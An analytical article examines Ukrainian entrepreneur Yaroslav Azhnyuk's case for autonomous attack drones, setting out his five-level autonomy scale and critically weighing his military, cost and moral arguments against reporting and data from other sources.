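# Yaroslav Azhnyuk's case for autonomous AI drones in Ukraine's defence

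## Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law and the five levels of drone autonomy

Yaroslav Azhnyuk is a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur. He co-founded Petcube, which makes cameras for watching pets, and now runs The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company whose software lets small attack drones steer themselves into a target. He argues publicly that Ukraine needs drones that can do more and more of a mission without a pilot, that building them is a moral duty while Russia is attacking the country, and that Western armies are falling behind. He set out this case in *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*, a two-hour Latent Space podcast interview recorded on 10 April 2026. Much of his case relies on a scale of five levels of drone autonomy that he drew up.

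### From pet cameras to weapons

Azhnyuk grew up in Kyiv in a family of academics and studied applied mathematics at the Kyiv Polytechnic. From 2014 to 2020 he lived in San Francisco, building Petcube, whose cameras let owners watch their pets from a phone and throw them treats. Late on 23 February 2022, hours before Russia invaded, he and his fiancée flew back to Kyiv from Lviv, where they had been looking at a church for their wedding. He resigned as Petcube's chief executive on the day of the invasion, according to the drone news site DroneXL, summarising a *New York Times* profile.

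At first he lobbied members of the US Congress for aid. He says he also helped start Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed cluster for defence technology, and D3, an investment fund associated with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2023, expecting a long war and a new arms race, he founded two companies in Kyiv. The Fourth Law, whose name plays on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, set out to make drones autonomous. Odd Systems, which he started with colleagues from Petcube, set out to make thermal cameras, which detect heat and so work at night.

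Axon, the American maker of Tasers, took a stake in The Fourth Law in February 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine's The Fourth Law Secures Investment From Axon to Scale Drone AI*. On 1 December 2026 Azhnyuk announced that The Fourth Law and its sister company, Odd Systems, would merge under The Fourth Law's name. Stanislavova (2026) reports in *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* that demand for both the cameras and the guidance systems had exceeded production. The companies did not disclose the terms of the merger.

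### FPV drones, jamming and the radio horizon

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot flies using live video from its camera. Most carry an explosive charge and fly only once, crashing into the target. In an example Azhnyuk gives Latent Space, the crew of a reconnaissance drone spots a Russian vehicle and passes its position to an FPV team some ten kilometres behind the front line. The FPV pilot strikes the vehicle, and the reconnaissance crew confirms the hit. If no reconnaissance drone is free, the team may send a second FPV drone to see what the first one did. Azhnyuk says Ukrainian units have little interest in a model that cannot fly at least 20 to 25 kilometres, and that many hits happen at 30 to 40.

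All of this depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer broadcasts noise that drowns out the real signal on the frequency a receiver uses. The command receiver is on the drone, so a jammer near the target can cut the pilot's control just as the drone arrives. The video receiver is at the pilot's end, and jamming there can cut off the pilot's view long before the drone nears its target. Azhnyuk counts these as two separate ways for a mission to fail. Jammers can also block satellite navigation, which leaves the drone or its pilot without a reliable position.

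The other obstacle, which exists even without enemy interference, is the radio horizon. Radio links of this kind work along a more or less straight line, and beyond a certain distance the ground blocks them. Over smooth terrain, with the pilot's antenna near the ground, a drone at a height of *h* metres can hold a link over roughly 4.1 × √*h* kilometres. That is about 41 kilometres at a height of 100 metres, 32 at 60 metres and 18 at 20 metres. This rule of thumb fits Azhnyuk's remark that pilots working at 30 to 40 kilometres may start to lose the link at altitudes of 60 to 100 metres. The link is most at risk during the dive, because the drone has to descend to reach vehicles and infantry, and the picture may vanish for the last 20 to 60 metres. Hills or woods along the way reduce the range further.

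A fibre-optic drone avoids both problems by sending its signals through a thin cable that it unspools behind it. However, Azhnyuk estimates that the cable adds about three kilograms for a 20-kilometre flight, and he puts the practical limit at around 30 kilometres. The Fourth Law uses software to move some of the pilot's work on to the drone, so that losing the link matters less. A drone can also combine this software with a cable.

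### The five levels

Azhnyuk's scale divides that work into five parts: terminal guidance, bombing, target detection and engagement decision, navigation, and take-off and landing. The company's July 2025 funding announcement, carried in Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, lists the same five in slightly different words. Azhnyuk says other firms in the industry have since adopted the scale.

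**Level one, terminal guidance**, covers only the final approach. The Fourth Law's product for this level is TFL-1, an onboard computer that other manufacturers build into their drones. The pilot flies the drone out manually, finds the target on the video feed and locks on to it from about 500 metres. The software then tracks the target in the camera image and corrects the drone's course. If a jammer or a hill cuts the link after lock-on, the pilot loses the video but the drone continues to the target.

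A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched the sequence in a field outside Kyiv, with an unarmed drone. The pilot selected a dilapidated car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor signalled the lock, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the moving car. The manufacturer's team ran the demonstration on a target it had arranged, so the demonstration shows how the function works but not how often it works under fire.

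Some newer drones lock on from farther away. The Kolibri 10 Advance, which combines TFL-1 with an airframe from the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries, can lock on to a target up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour, according to the specifications in DroneXL (2026). If jamming cuts the pilot's control earlier in the flight, TFL-1's cruise mode holds the drone's trajectory until control returns, as the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor explains.

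At level one, a person still does nearly everything, from finding the target to judging what it is and choosing to attack it. But the moment they lock the drone onto the target may be their last chance to judge it, because nobody can call the drone off if the link then fails.

**Level two, bombing**, applies the same idea to a drone that drops its munition and flies home. The calculation differs because a falling bomb keeps the drone's forward speed and drifts with the wind. The Fourth Law launched its bombing module, TFL-2, in 2025. As at level one, the operator designates a target and switches on the attack mode. The module tracks the target, works out the release point from speed, wind and altitude, guides the drone there and releases the munition. The drone then steadies itself, climbs out of the area and hands control back to the operator for the return flight.

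**Level three** is the first level at which the software chooses targets. Azhnyuk calls it "autonomous target detection and engagement decision", while the roadmap in Ukraine's Arms Monitor calls it "Autonomous Search and Destroy". The software searches the camera picture for the kinds of target it has learned to recognise and selects which to attack. A person sets the area and the kinds of target beforehand, and may still fly the drone there. Most of the moral argument about these weapons concerns this level.

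The name of level three combines two functions that a product can separate: detecting a target and deciding to engage it. The Fourth Law sells a detection module for interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air. The module looks for Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. When it finds one in the thermal image, it outlines the drone in green and follows it across the screen. The pilot keeps full control and decides when and from which direction to attempt the interception. The module therefore covers only the detection half of level three, although the developers say they are also working on the engagement decision.

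At **level four, navigation**, the drone flies itself to a destination that a person has picked. The company specifies that it must navigate without GPS, because a drone that depends on satellite signals gets lost when a jammer blocks them. If the drone has no level-three software, a person must also be watching when it arrives, to pick the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from a Washington think tank, notes that autonomous navigation reduces the skill needed to fly the drone, so more soldiers can use it.

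At **level five, take-off and landing**, the drone takes off and lands by itself. A person sets it out, gives it a task and collects it afterwards. A drone that blows itself up doesn't need to land, so level five matters most for bombers and reconnaissance drones.

### A bomber mission from start to finish

Azhnyuk illustrates full autonomy with a single flight that combines all five functions. A soldier takes out a smartphone and, instead of flying the drone, tells it: "We are here. The bad guys are here. Go and get them."

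The drone takes off (level five) and heads in the given direction, working out its position on the map (level four). It searches the area the soldier marked. When the software recognises enemy soldiers or equipment, it selects what to attack (level three) and the drone drops its bombs (level two). The drone stays to film the damage, a step that has no level on the scale, then flies back and lands. If there was no radio link during the mission, the soldier picks up the drone and learns what it did from the recording.

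Today's pilots need a couple of months' training and may spend half an hour flying a single drone to its target. Azhnyuk likens the change to ride-hailing, where the passenger names a destination and leaves the driving to someone else. He told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that a fully autonomous drone will be "like a grenade", usable by any soldier with basic skills.

One of the podcast's hosts asked whether this meant that no human ever makes a decision. Azhnyuk replied that a human decides at the beginning, as when a crew fires artillery, and that nobody stops a shell 500 metres short of the target to ask whether it should strike. Under this description, the soldier chooses a place and a purpose, and the software selects which vehicle or person there to attack. The soldier may not know what the drone attacked until it returns.

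### Comparison with self-driving cars

Azhnyuk says that the levels of self-driving inspired the five-level scale, but concedes that the two do not map directly onto each other. They differ more than he suggests in the interview.

The car scale comes from SAE International, an engineering society, and it ranks how much of the driving a human still has to do or oversee. At level two the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver has to watch the road all the time. At level three the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level four the car needs no such fallback within a limited area or set of conditions, and at level five it needs none anywhere. Each step up takes something away from the driver's duty to supervise. (In the interview Azhnyuk places Waymo's robotaxis at level four because remote staff help them out of trouble. On SAE's definitions the reason is rather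 that they drive only in certain places and conditions.)

The civilian drone industry has a scale built in the same way, Drone Industry Insights' *The 5 Levels of Drone Autonomy*. At level three, the drone flies itself and alerts the pilot if it needs help, and the pilot has to stay ready to take over. The consultancy also says that automatic take-off and landing, which is the top level on Azhnyuk's scale, makes a drone easier to handle but "does not make it more autonomous".

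Azhnyuk's levels are better read as a list of separate tasks, in roughly the order the company plans to automate them. He sometimes describes them that way, as when he told NPR that the technology allows a drone to navigate without a human, or to choose a target, or to fly toward one. A drone could therefore have level four, autonomous navigation, without level three, autonomous target selection. It would find its own way across 40 kilometres of jammed airspace, and a person watching over a video link would then pick the target. A drone could also have level three without level four, with a pilot steering it by hand into an area where the software chooses the target. Of the two, the drone with the higher level is the one that leaves the decision to attack with a human.

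To judge how much control people keep over a drone, it is more useful to ask whether its functions include level three, and whether both halves of that level are switched on, than to rely on the highest level it has reached, which is a poor guide.

### The eight dimensions of the battlefield

The levels of autonomy describe a single machine. Azhnyuk also lists eight "dimensions" that determine whether autonomy is useful in a war, and the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a strike drone made by The Fourth Law, can illustrate them all. The first dimension is the level of autonomy, which for this drone is one. The second is the platform, here a quadcopter; the same software would need fresh work to run on a fixed-wing aircraft or a boat. The third is the domain, which is ground to ground because a team on the ground launches the drone at targets on the ground, whereas an interceptor works from ground to air.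 The fourth covers group arrangements such as swarms, in which many drones share information and divide up tasks, but the Lupynis attacks alone. The fifth is the environment, which includes light, weather, season and the target's surroundings. A truck under trees on a winter night is a different problem from a truck on an open road at noon, and the drone comes in a night version. The sixth is command and control, which for this drone means a pilot who gets a target from a reconnaissance crew, though Azhnyuk has in mind the coordination of tens of thousands of machines. The seventh is infrastructure, which consists of the simulator, the training school and the software updates that support the product. The eighth is distribution, where Azhnyuk calls 100 drones and 100,000 drones "two very different ballgames".

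### What is in use at the end of 2026

The Fourth Law has progressed most visibly in distribution. Pilots of Ukraine's 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade have flown drones with TFL-1 since March 2025. RBC-Ukraine later reported that around 20 brigades were using it, and by February 2026 Kyiv Post was reporting more than 50 military units. The figure at the merger in December was more than 70. These counts come largely from the company and mix brigades with "units" of unstated size, so they are better evidence that use has grown than of how fast it has grown.

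The merger announcement also gave a larger figure. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026), the two companies' cameras and autonomy modules are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from over 200 manufacturers. That total includes both drones that can steer themselves and drones that only carry one of the cameras. DroneXL, citing the news outlet *The Defender*, gives a narrower estimate of tens of thousands of drones with TFL modules leaving Ukrainian assembly lines each month. According to Azhnyuk, Ukraine's publicly stated target for 2026 was seven million FPV drones, or about 580,000 a month. Even 90,000 modules a month would equip around 15 per cent of them. Other firms also sell terminal guidance (Azhnyuk jokes that some 200 Ukrainian companies are attempting it), so the share of all new drones with level-one autonomy is probably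 higher, but the sources give no count.

Most of these products operate at level one. The Kolibri 10 Advance, which Ukrainian units have been able to order through state procurement since July 2026, leaves a human to find the target and commit to the strike. The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR for its October 2026 report that people select the targets for the company's drones. Level two is on sale as TFL-2, and the Shahed module covers the detection half of level three.

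Azhnyuk told Latent Space in April 2026 that full autonomy "is happening as we speak", but the evidence from that month is of trials. DroneXL, citing the *New York Times* profile, reported that Odd Systems was testing drones that fly an entire route alone and strike targets matching a database loaded before take-off. A geofence, a boundary set in the software, keeps them from attacking anything outside a designated zone. Small Wars Journal has relayed, with some caution, a report that another Ukrainian maker's drone killed two Russian soldiers with no human in the loop in a one-off test. The journal adds that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

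## The military argument: jamming, manpower and cost

Azhnyuk's military case has three premises. The first is that jamming and the radio horizon cause radio links to drones to fail. The second is that Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia. The third is that a drone that can operate without a radio link does not need its own pilot, so one person could direct many drones. If all three hold, Ukraine can make up for its shortage of soldiers by building more drones.

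The first two premises are fairly well supported. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex describes a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Russia's manpower advantage is usually estimated at about three to one, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Ukrainian officers and officials told CSIS that their central aim is to replace soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems.

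The third premise is mostly a forecast. A pilot whose drone has terminal guidance may still spend half an hour flying it to the target, so the software saves manpower only by producing more hits per hour of piloting. For one person to direct many drones, the drones need to navigate and choose targets by themselves. Ukrainian units have attacked with swarms, but each raid used only a few drones, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed in Novyny.LIVE's *Ukrainian forces hit the enemy with swarms of “smart” drones*. The Fourth Law itself told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI will not replace operators in the next two to three years, though it will lighten their work. Shorter training is a nearer-term gain. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while Azhnyuk says an ordinary FPV pilot needs a couple of months.

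Even if the third premise comes true, drones would still not hold ground. Azhnyuk told Latent Space that a man in a dugout with an automatic weapon still keeps the enemy from taking it, and that he expects infantry to be needed "for a while". Russia builds drones too, and Azhnyuk puts FPV output in 2025 at about four million for Ukraine and perhaps a fifth less for Russia. Ukraine is better placed to compete on production than on recruitment, but on those figures its lead is modest, and it would matter less if Russian drones became equally autonomous.

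### One brigade's results

Azhnyuk's main evidence comes from a user of the company's drones whose call sign is Grom. Azhnyuk told Latent Space that with terminal guidance alone, Grom's mission success rate rose from 20 to 71 per cent and his "kill zone" grew from three kilometres to ten.

When one of the hosts asked what counts as success, Azhnyuk listed ways a mission can go wrong. The drone may damage a target without destroying it, hit it but fail to explode, or never arrive because of jamming, the radio horizon, a broken motor or a navigation mistake. He didn't say which of these Grom counts as failures, or how many flights the two percentages are based on.

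The definition can change the result by a factor of two, as a count from someone with no module to sell makes clear. In War on the Rocks, a writer named Jajcay reports statistics he collected while serving with a drone team in Ukraine. He counted a sortie as a hit if the drone flew all the way to the intended target, identified it correctly, struck it and detonated. By that standard 43 per cent succeeded. When he included strikes that commanders had requested and the team had turned down, because of weather, technical faults or jamming, the rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. (For every 100 sorties flown, that implies somewhere between 43 and 115 requests declined.)

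So baselines of 20 and 43 per cent could describe much the same unit. If Grom's 20 per cent includes declined missions and his 71 per cent doesn't, a large part of the improvement comes from the difference in counting. The figures could also understate the improvement, because crews with terminal guidance will presumably accept missions they would once have refused. Those harder missions would lower the success rate per flight even as total hits rose.

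Jajcay's figures may also be out of date. Trench Art argues that the spread of AI terminal guidance since his tour has largely solved the jamming problem he described. But results from drones with the software vary widely. Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, summarises reporting by *Le Monde* on two early customers. One unit's first ten test launches with TFL-1 all hit. A pilot in the Nemesis brigade said that roughly half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded. With so few strikes, ten hits out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent, a range that just includes Grom's figure.

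Other sources give higher numbers. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's preliminary results showed a rise from 20 to 80 per cent. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises success from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. This gives his figures only limited support, because the CSIS study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It also says that the forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point, which is a looser standard than Jajcay's. None of these figures comes from a comparison of drones with and without the module in the same sector and weeks, against the same kinds of target.

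The growth of Grom's kill zone is even weaker evidence. Azhnyuk defines the kill zone as the area where a drone is almost certain to destroy any enemy who enters. The zone has deepened along the whole front, from a couple of kilometres to 15, 20 or more, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Kill Zone* (2026). The institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes how Kyiv set up five drone regiments and brigades to push the zone from 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the enemy's forward troops. More drones and dedicated crews would have extended Grom's reach to some degree without any AI.

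The radio horizon alone can't account for the change either. Azhnyuk says crews usually launch from about ten kilometres behind the front line, so targets three and ten kilometres past it are about 13 and 20 kilometres away. Over smooth ground, a pilot would lose the picture at a height of about 10 metres for the nearer target and 24 metres for the farther one. In a steep dive, those extra 14 metres add about a second of blind flight. If terminal guidance did triple Grom's reach, most of the benefit must have come from overcoming signal loss caused by hills, trees and jamming.

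### What a successful strike costs

The company usually states the improvement as a multiple of the success rate. In July 2025 Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* reported two to five times the success rate for 10 to 20 per cent more cost. UNITED24 Media later quoted Azhnyuk as saying two to four times for 10 per cent more. Grom's improvement, a factor of about 3.5, falls within both ranges.

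The average cost of one success is the price of a drone divided by its success rate. Azhnyuk uses $400 as a round price for an FPV drone, and a 10 per cent surcharge raises that to $440.

| Drone | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $400, no module, Grom's earlier rate | 20% | $2,000 |
| $400, Jajcay's rate per sortie | 43% | $930 |
| $440, with module, Nemesis brigade's first strikes | 50% | $880 |
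| $440, with module, Grom's later rate | 71% | $620 |

On Grom's figures, the module cuts the cost per success by more than two thirds. If the success rate really rises from Jajcay's 43 per cent to the Nemesis brigade's 50, the saving is about 5 per cent. The surcharge may also be too low. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* prices the module at roughly $70, which adds 17.5 per cent to a $400 drone and brings Grom's cost per success to about $660.

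The module is so cheap, however, that it pays for itself even if the company exaggerates badly. If it adds 10 per cent to the price of a drone, the army breaks even when the success rate rises from 20 to 22 per cent. If it adds $70, the rate has to reach 23.5 per cent. This calculation also leaves out the risk to the crew. A team that needs five launches for one success spends far longer near the front, exposed to Russian drones, than a team that needs one or two. CSIS reports a drop from eight or nine drones per target to one or two.

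### The 10,000-fold claim

Azhnyuk expects far more from full autonomy. He told Latent Space that it would make an FPV drone four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, more capable. He multiplies three factors: 100 times as many people could use the drone, because they would need no training; missions would succeed ten times as often; and each drone would be ten times as useful, because it could drop bombs and return instead of blowing itself up. In the same conversation he rated today's FPV drone about three orders of magnitude above an artillery shell, though he conceded that it lacks a shell's firepower. Together, the two estimates imply that one autonomous drone is worth ten million shells, so they are hard to treat as measurements.

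The factor for success is limited because no drone can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. A 20 per cent baseline can rise fivefold at most, and if terminal guidance has already brought the rate to 71 per cent, full autonomy can multiply it by only 1.4. A tenfold rise needs a baseline of 10 per cent or less. Azhnyuk gave that baseline to WhoWhatWhy, saying that only about 10 per cent of human-controlled attack drones hit their targets, and heavy jamming might well produce it. But a rise from 10 per cent to 100 would require every mission to succeed, and autonomy does not prevent broken motors, dud warheads or soldiers with shotguns from stopping a drone. A rise from 5 per cent to 50 is more plausible in the worst-jammed sectors.

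A hundredfold increase in users produces more strikes only if there are enough drones for them to launch. Ukraine's target of seven million FPV drones for 2026 comes to about 19,000 a day. At half an hour each, those flights would take some 9,600 hours, which 2,400 pilots could cover by flying four hours a day each. Real units need many more people, since crews rest, move, wait for targets and take losses. But even if the true requirement were ten times higher, at 24,000, a hundredfold increase would mean 2.4 million people sharing 19,000 drones a day. Simpler controls would still be valuable because an infantry platoon could launch its own drone at once instead of calling for a specialist crew, but that gain in speed and flexibility doesn't justify multiplying the drone's effect by 100.

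Reuse applies to bombers, since a drone that explodes on impact flies only once, whatever software it runs. For bombers to average ten missions each, no more than about one flight in ten can end in a loss. If the enemy brings down three in ten, the average falls to just over three missions. Pilots can already fly bombers home by hand, so part of this gain comes from dropping bombs rather than exploding on impact, and would exist without autonomy.

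With supply fixed and a 20 per cent success rate to start from, a generous estimate is that autonomy could therefore multiply exploding drones' successful strikes by up to five. For a bomber that starts from 10 per cent, comes to succeed almost every time and survives ten flights, the factor could approach 100. Azhnyuk used the smaller of his figures with the Kyiv Independent, when he spoke of multiplying Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100".

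### Fibre-optic cable as the rival solution

An army can avoid radio jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable, but Azhnyuk objects to the weight, range and price. He says an empty spool weighs about 800 grams and each ten kilometres of fibre adds roughly another kilogram. A drone that has to fly 20 kilometres on a cable needs larger, 15-inch propellers, can carry only one or two kilograms of explosive, and turns more slowly. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, cites a Ukrainian radio expert, Serhiy Beskrestnov, who similarly says that adding a cable to Russia's Molniya drones means a smaller warhead and a shorter range.

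Azhnyuk says that the price of optical fibre rose from about $4 to $32 a kilometre within a few months in early 2026, because builders of AI data centres were buying up the same product. The price of 20 kilometres rose from $80 to $640, which is more than the $400 drone itself. At the higher price, the drone and its cable cost $1,040, so even if the drone never failed, it would cost more per success than Grom's AI-guided drones, at $620. At the lower price, they cost $480, and the drone would match Grom's cost per success if it succeeded 77 per cent of the time. Compared with an ordinary radio drone that succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the cable is worth buying even at $32 a kilometre, provided that it raises the success rate above 52 per cent.

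Ukrainian units have bought a lot of cable. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 cable drones made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. This is the best evidence against the idea that AI has made cable obsolete, though one branch's choice doesn't prove that cable is better value, since the price may have fallen again and units often take what the supply system offers. Cable also lets the pilot see the target until impact and doesn't need image-recognition software.

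The comparison changes beyond about 30 kilometres. The National Guard's Azov Brigade also flies the Hornet, a partly AI-guided attack drone. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 report, counts 13 videos of Hornet strikes by various Ukrainian units, nine of them more than 80 kilometres from the front, which is farther than any practical cable reaches.

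Azhnyuk's reply to the cable argument is that fibre makes the link more resilient, while "AI replaces a human". He imagines AI controlling hundreds of cable drones that would otherwise each need an operator. The distinction is sound, because cable deals with jamming but doesn't solve the manpower problem. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv observed that the Russians there still relied mainly on radio drones because they lacked trained operators for fibre-optic ones. But Azhnyuk's reply works only for drones that replace the pilot. At level one, drones still need a pilot, and cable and terminal guidance compete directly.

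### Processors, sensors and camouflage

Ukrainian technologists concluded as early as 2023 that autonomy could win the war, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026). But replacing the pilot takes better hardware than following a target the pilot has already chosen. A drone that has lost its link has only its onboard computer, and the Kyiv Independent describes the limit on what a drone can carry as a major barrier. The Fourth Law's bombing module uses a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive single-board computer. Better cameras also raise the price. The standard Lupynis with terminal guidance sells for 20,500 hryvnias ($480), while the night version with a thermal camera costs 48,000 (about $1,120), according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. At a 71 per cent success rate, the night version costs nearly $1,600 per success. A bomber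 with the same price that survived ten flights would cost $112 a flight, so the cost of good sensors matters much more for drones that destroy themselves.

Weak sensors already cause problems in tests. The Kyiv Independent watched a trial in which an attack drone used its own camera to find a car that a reconnaissance drone had photographed. Light rain blurred the lens and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it reached the car. An engineer quoted by Velhan says that recognising soldiers on foot with confidence is extremely difficult without advanced optics. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's vast store of battlefield footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, and that software trained on it can tell a tank from a person but not much more. Fully autonomous drones have too short a combat record to show how often such weaknesses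 matter. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that Ukraine's one-off test involved ten drones. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that a fully AI-guided Russian drone hit a wall before reaching its target in July 2026, killing three civilians.

CSIS reports that AI software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, provided that developers keep retraining it on fresh battlefield data, but that difficulty in tracking camouflaged targets is among the problems that have slowed deployment. The Fourth Law's system can tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart, according to WhoWhatWhy, whose reporter watched the company's tests on an old Lada near Kyiv. Even if the software recognises the decoys that Russia uses today, an enemy who learns which features the software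 relies on can build new decoys that imitate them. The risk also grows with autonomy. With terminal guidance, a pilot has already judged the target and the software only has to keep tracking it through shadows and trees. A drone that selects its own target can hit a dummy or fly past a real tank under a net.

Some Ukrainian developers have concluded that full autonomy isn't worth pursuing. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the drone-guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm is not pursuing it because even Tesla, with its enormous resources, has spent ten years on self-driving without making a product people can be sure of. Azhnyuk accepts the comparison with cars but still thinks full autonomy is worth pursuing. He told Latent Space that each new level of autonomy has brought many unusual cases to handle and a wide gap between a prototype and something ready for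 millions of drones. He expects fully autonomous drones to develop much as self-driving cars have, though he says AI coding tools might speed this up a great deal.

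## The moral argument, human control and regulation

Azhnyuk's reasons for pursuing full autonomy are moral as well as military. He told Latent Space that, given Bucha, the abducted children and the attempt to destroy a whole nation, not fighting back would be immoral. But a country's right to defend itself doesn't settle which weapons it may use, or how much of the decision to kill it may leave to software. Azhnyuk makes five further claims on those questions, some much better than others.

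### The wolf in the forest

One of the podcast's hosts told Azhnyuk that "this technology is not going to stay with you", because he would probably sell it to other people one day. Azhnyuk accepted that a maker has some responsibility for how people use his tools, but said that only an imaginary world government was in a position to work out every consequence before building anything. He compared the situation to meeting a wolf in a forest, where a person deals with the wolf first and consults Greenpeace afterwards.

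This argument is good when the threat is immediate and people can still repair the side effects later. Terminal guidance largely meets those conditions, because it helps Ukrainian soldiers now and a pilot still picks the target. Software that picks targets by itself meets them less well, because it is easy to copy and hard to recall. Russian soldiers may also recover a working computer from each drone that fails to explode. The qualities Azhnyuk values most are also the most worrying once the technology spreads, because a weapon that is as simple as a grenade and needs no trained pilot or radio link would suit a criminal gang as well as a Ukrainian platoon.

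The International Committee of the Red Cross expects armed groups and criminal organisations to use autonomous weapons. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a position paper for a UN conference in November 2026, it argues that governments will find the risks far harder to contain once armies have widely deployed these weapons. It cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before such lasers became common, as an example of timely action.

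Azhnyuk replies that the "bad guys" are developing these systems too. If Russia and some 200 Ukrainian companies are all working on drone autonomy, the technology will spread whether or not The Fourth Law takes part. That reduces the company's share of the blame, but also its share of the credit, since other firms would have armed Ukraine anyway. However, Azhnyuk also says that his company seems to be the only one of the 200 to have solved terminal guidance. If so, its work matters more, both to Ukraine's defence and to what happens afterwards.

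The threat in Azhnyuk's wolf analogy is a good reason to build first, but not to leave out safeguards that take little time to add. One such safeguard is the geofence on Odd Systems' test drones, which didn't require anyone to stop work and consult outside groups.

### Knives, fire and calculators

Second, Azhnyuk argues that people can use any tool for good or ill. A knife can save a life in surgery or take one. He told NPR that people have had this concern since the invention of fire or steel, and that "in the end, it's the human that decides how to use that tool". In an interview that Ukraine's Arms Monitor quotes, he compares AI to nuclear energy, which people can also use for progress or destruction.

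The argument that people decide how to use a technology is too general to justify making a particular weapon. People also decide how to use nerve gas and anti-personnel mines, and most states have banned both by treaty. Nuclear energy is an awkward example for Azhnyuk, since governments license and inspect it because people can use it for good or harm.

Whether a human decides how to use the tool depends on the level of autonomy. At level one a human does, because a TFL-1 module, like a knife, doesn't choose its target. At level three the software selects what to attack. A person still decides to send the drone and remains responsible for sending it, but nobody decides to attack the particular target it hits.

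Azhnyuk also told NPR that his drones are "just sort of calculators", no more likely to start a Terminator uprising than a warehouse of artillery shells. That is a fair description of image-recognition software on a cheap computer. However, most objections to autonomous weapons concern software that mistakes one thing for another, not an uprising. Someone can notice a calculator's wrong answer before acting on it, but if a level-three drone without a radio link misidentifies a target, it attacks before anyone can catch the error.

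### The artillery comparison

The third claim is that a human always decides at some point, as a gun crew does when it fires a shell it can't call back. Two missions show how far this comparison applies.

In the first case, a pilot sees a tank on the video feed and locks on from 500 metres. The Lupynis flies at up to 80 kilometres an hour, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, so it takes about 23 seconds to reach the tank. The crew might climb out to surrender in that time, and the pilot can't stop the attack if the link has failed. But a shell fired at long range can take longer to land, and the gunners often haven't seen the target at all. Azhnyuk's comparison therefore holds in this case, and if anything it favours the drone.

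In the second mission, a soldier marks a wood 20 kilometres away and tells the drone to attack any military vehicle it finds there. The drone arrives 15 minutes later and starts to search. Suppose the wood contains a tank, a farmer's tractor and an ambulance. A shell would land near the point the gunners chose, whatever was there, but the drone goes to whichever vehicle its software finds to be the best match, and the soldier can't know beforehand which one that will be.

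The two weapons also fail in different ways. A gunner's misses scatter around the aiming point, so an officer can estimate how far they are likely to stray and keep the fire a safe distance from a school. A drone's mistakes depend on what looks like a target, so it could fly past the tank and accurately hit the tractor.

Azhnyuk could answer that armies also shell whole areas without knowing everyone who is there. A commander who does this properly has judged that the area holds only enemies, and the same judgement could justify sending an autonomous drone there. But that justification depends on who is in the area, not on the drone's resemblance to a shell. A landmine is a closer comparison, because a soldier chooses where to lay it and it later kills whoever steps on it. A drone can tell targets apart far better than a mine can, but it can also search for them.

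The line therefore falls at level three, at the decision to engage a target. Opponents of these weapons draw it in the same place. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) defines the weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention.

Requiring human approval doesn't ensure that a person judges each attack, however. Azhnyuk described to Latent Space a targeting system, of the kind US forces reportedly used against Iran, that searches all the available data and lists 1,027 targets for someone to approve by pressing OK. An officer would need almost three hours to spend ten seconds on each target, and one who only glanced at the list would approve every attack having judged hardly any of them.

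### Could it become immoral to use weapons without AI?

Azhnyuk predicts that in five to ten years it will be immoral to use weapons without AI, because such weapons will be more likely to cause unintended damage. He expects driving a car by hand on a public road to become immoral for the same reason. When one of the hosts worried that fog might make a drone attack the wrong thing, Azhnyuk replied that mortar fire can land half a kilometre off target.

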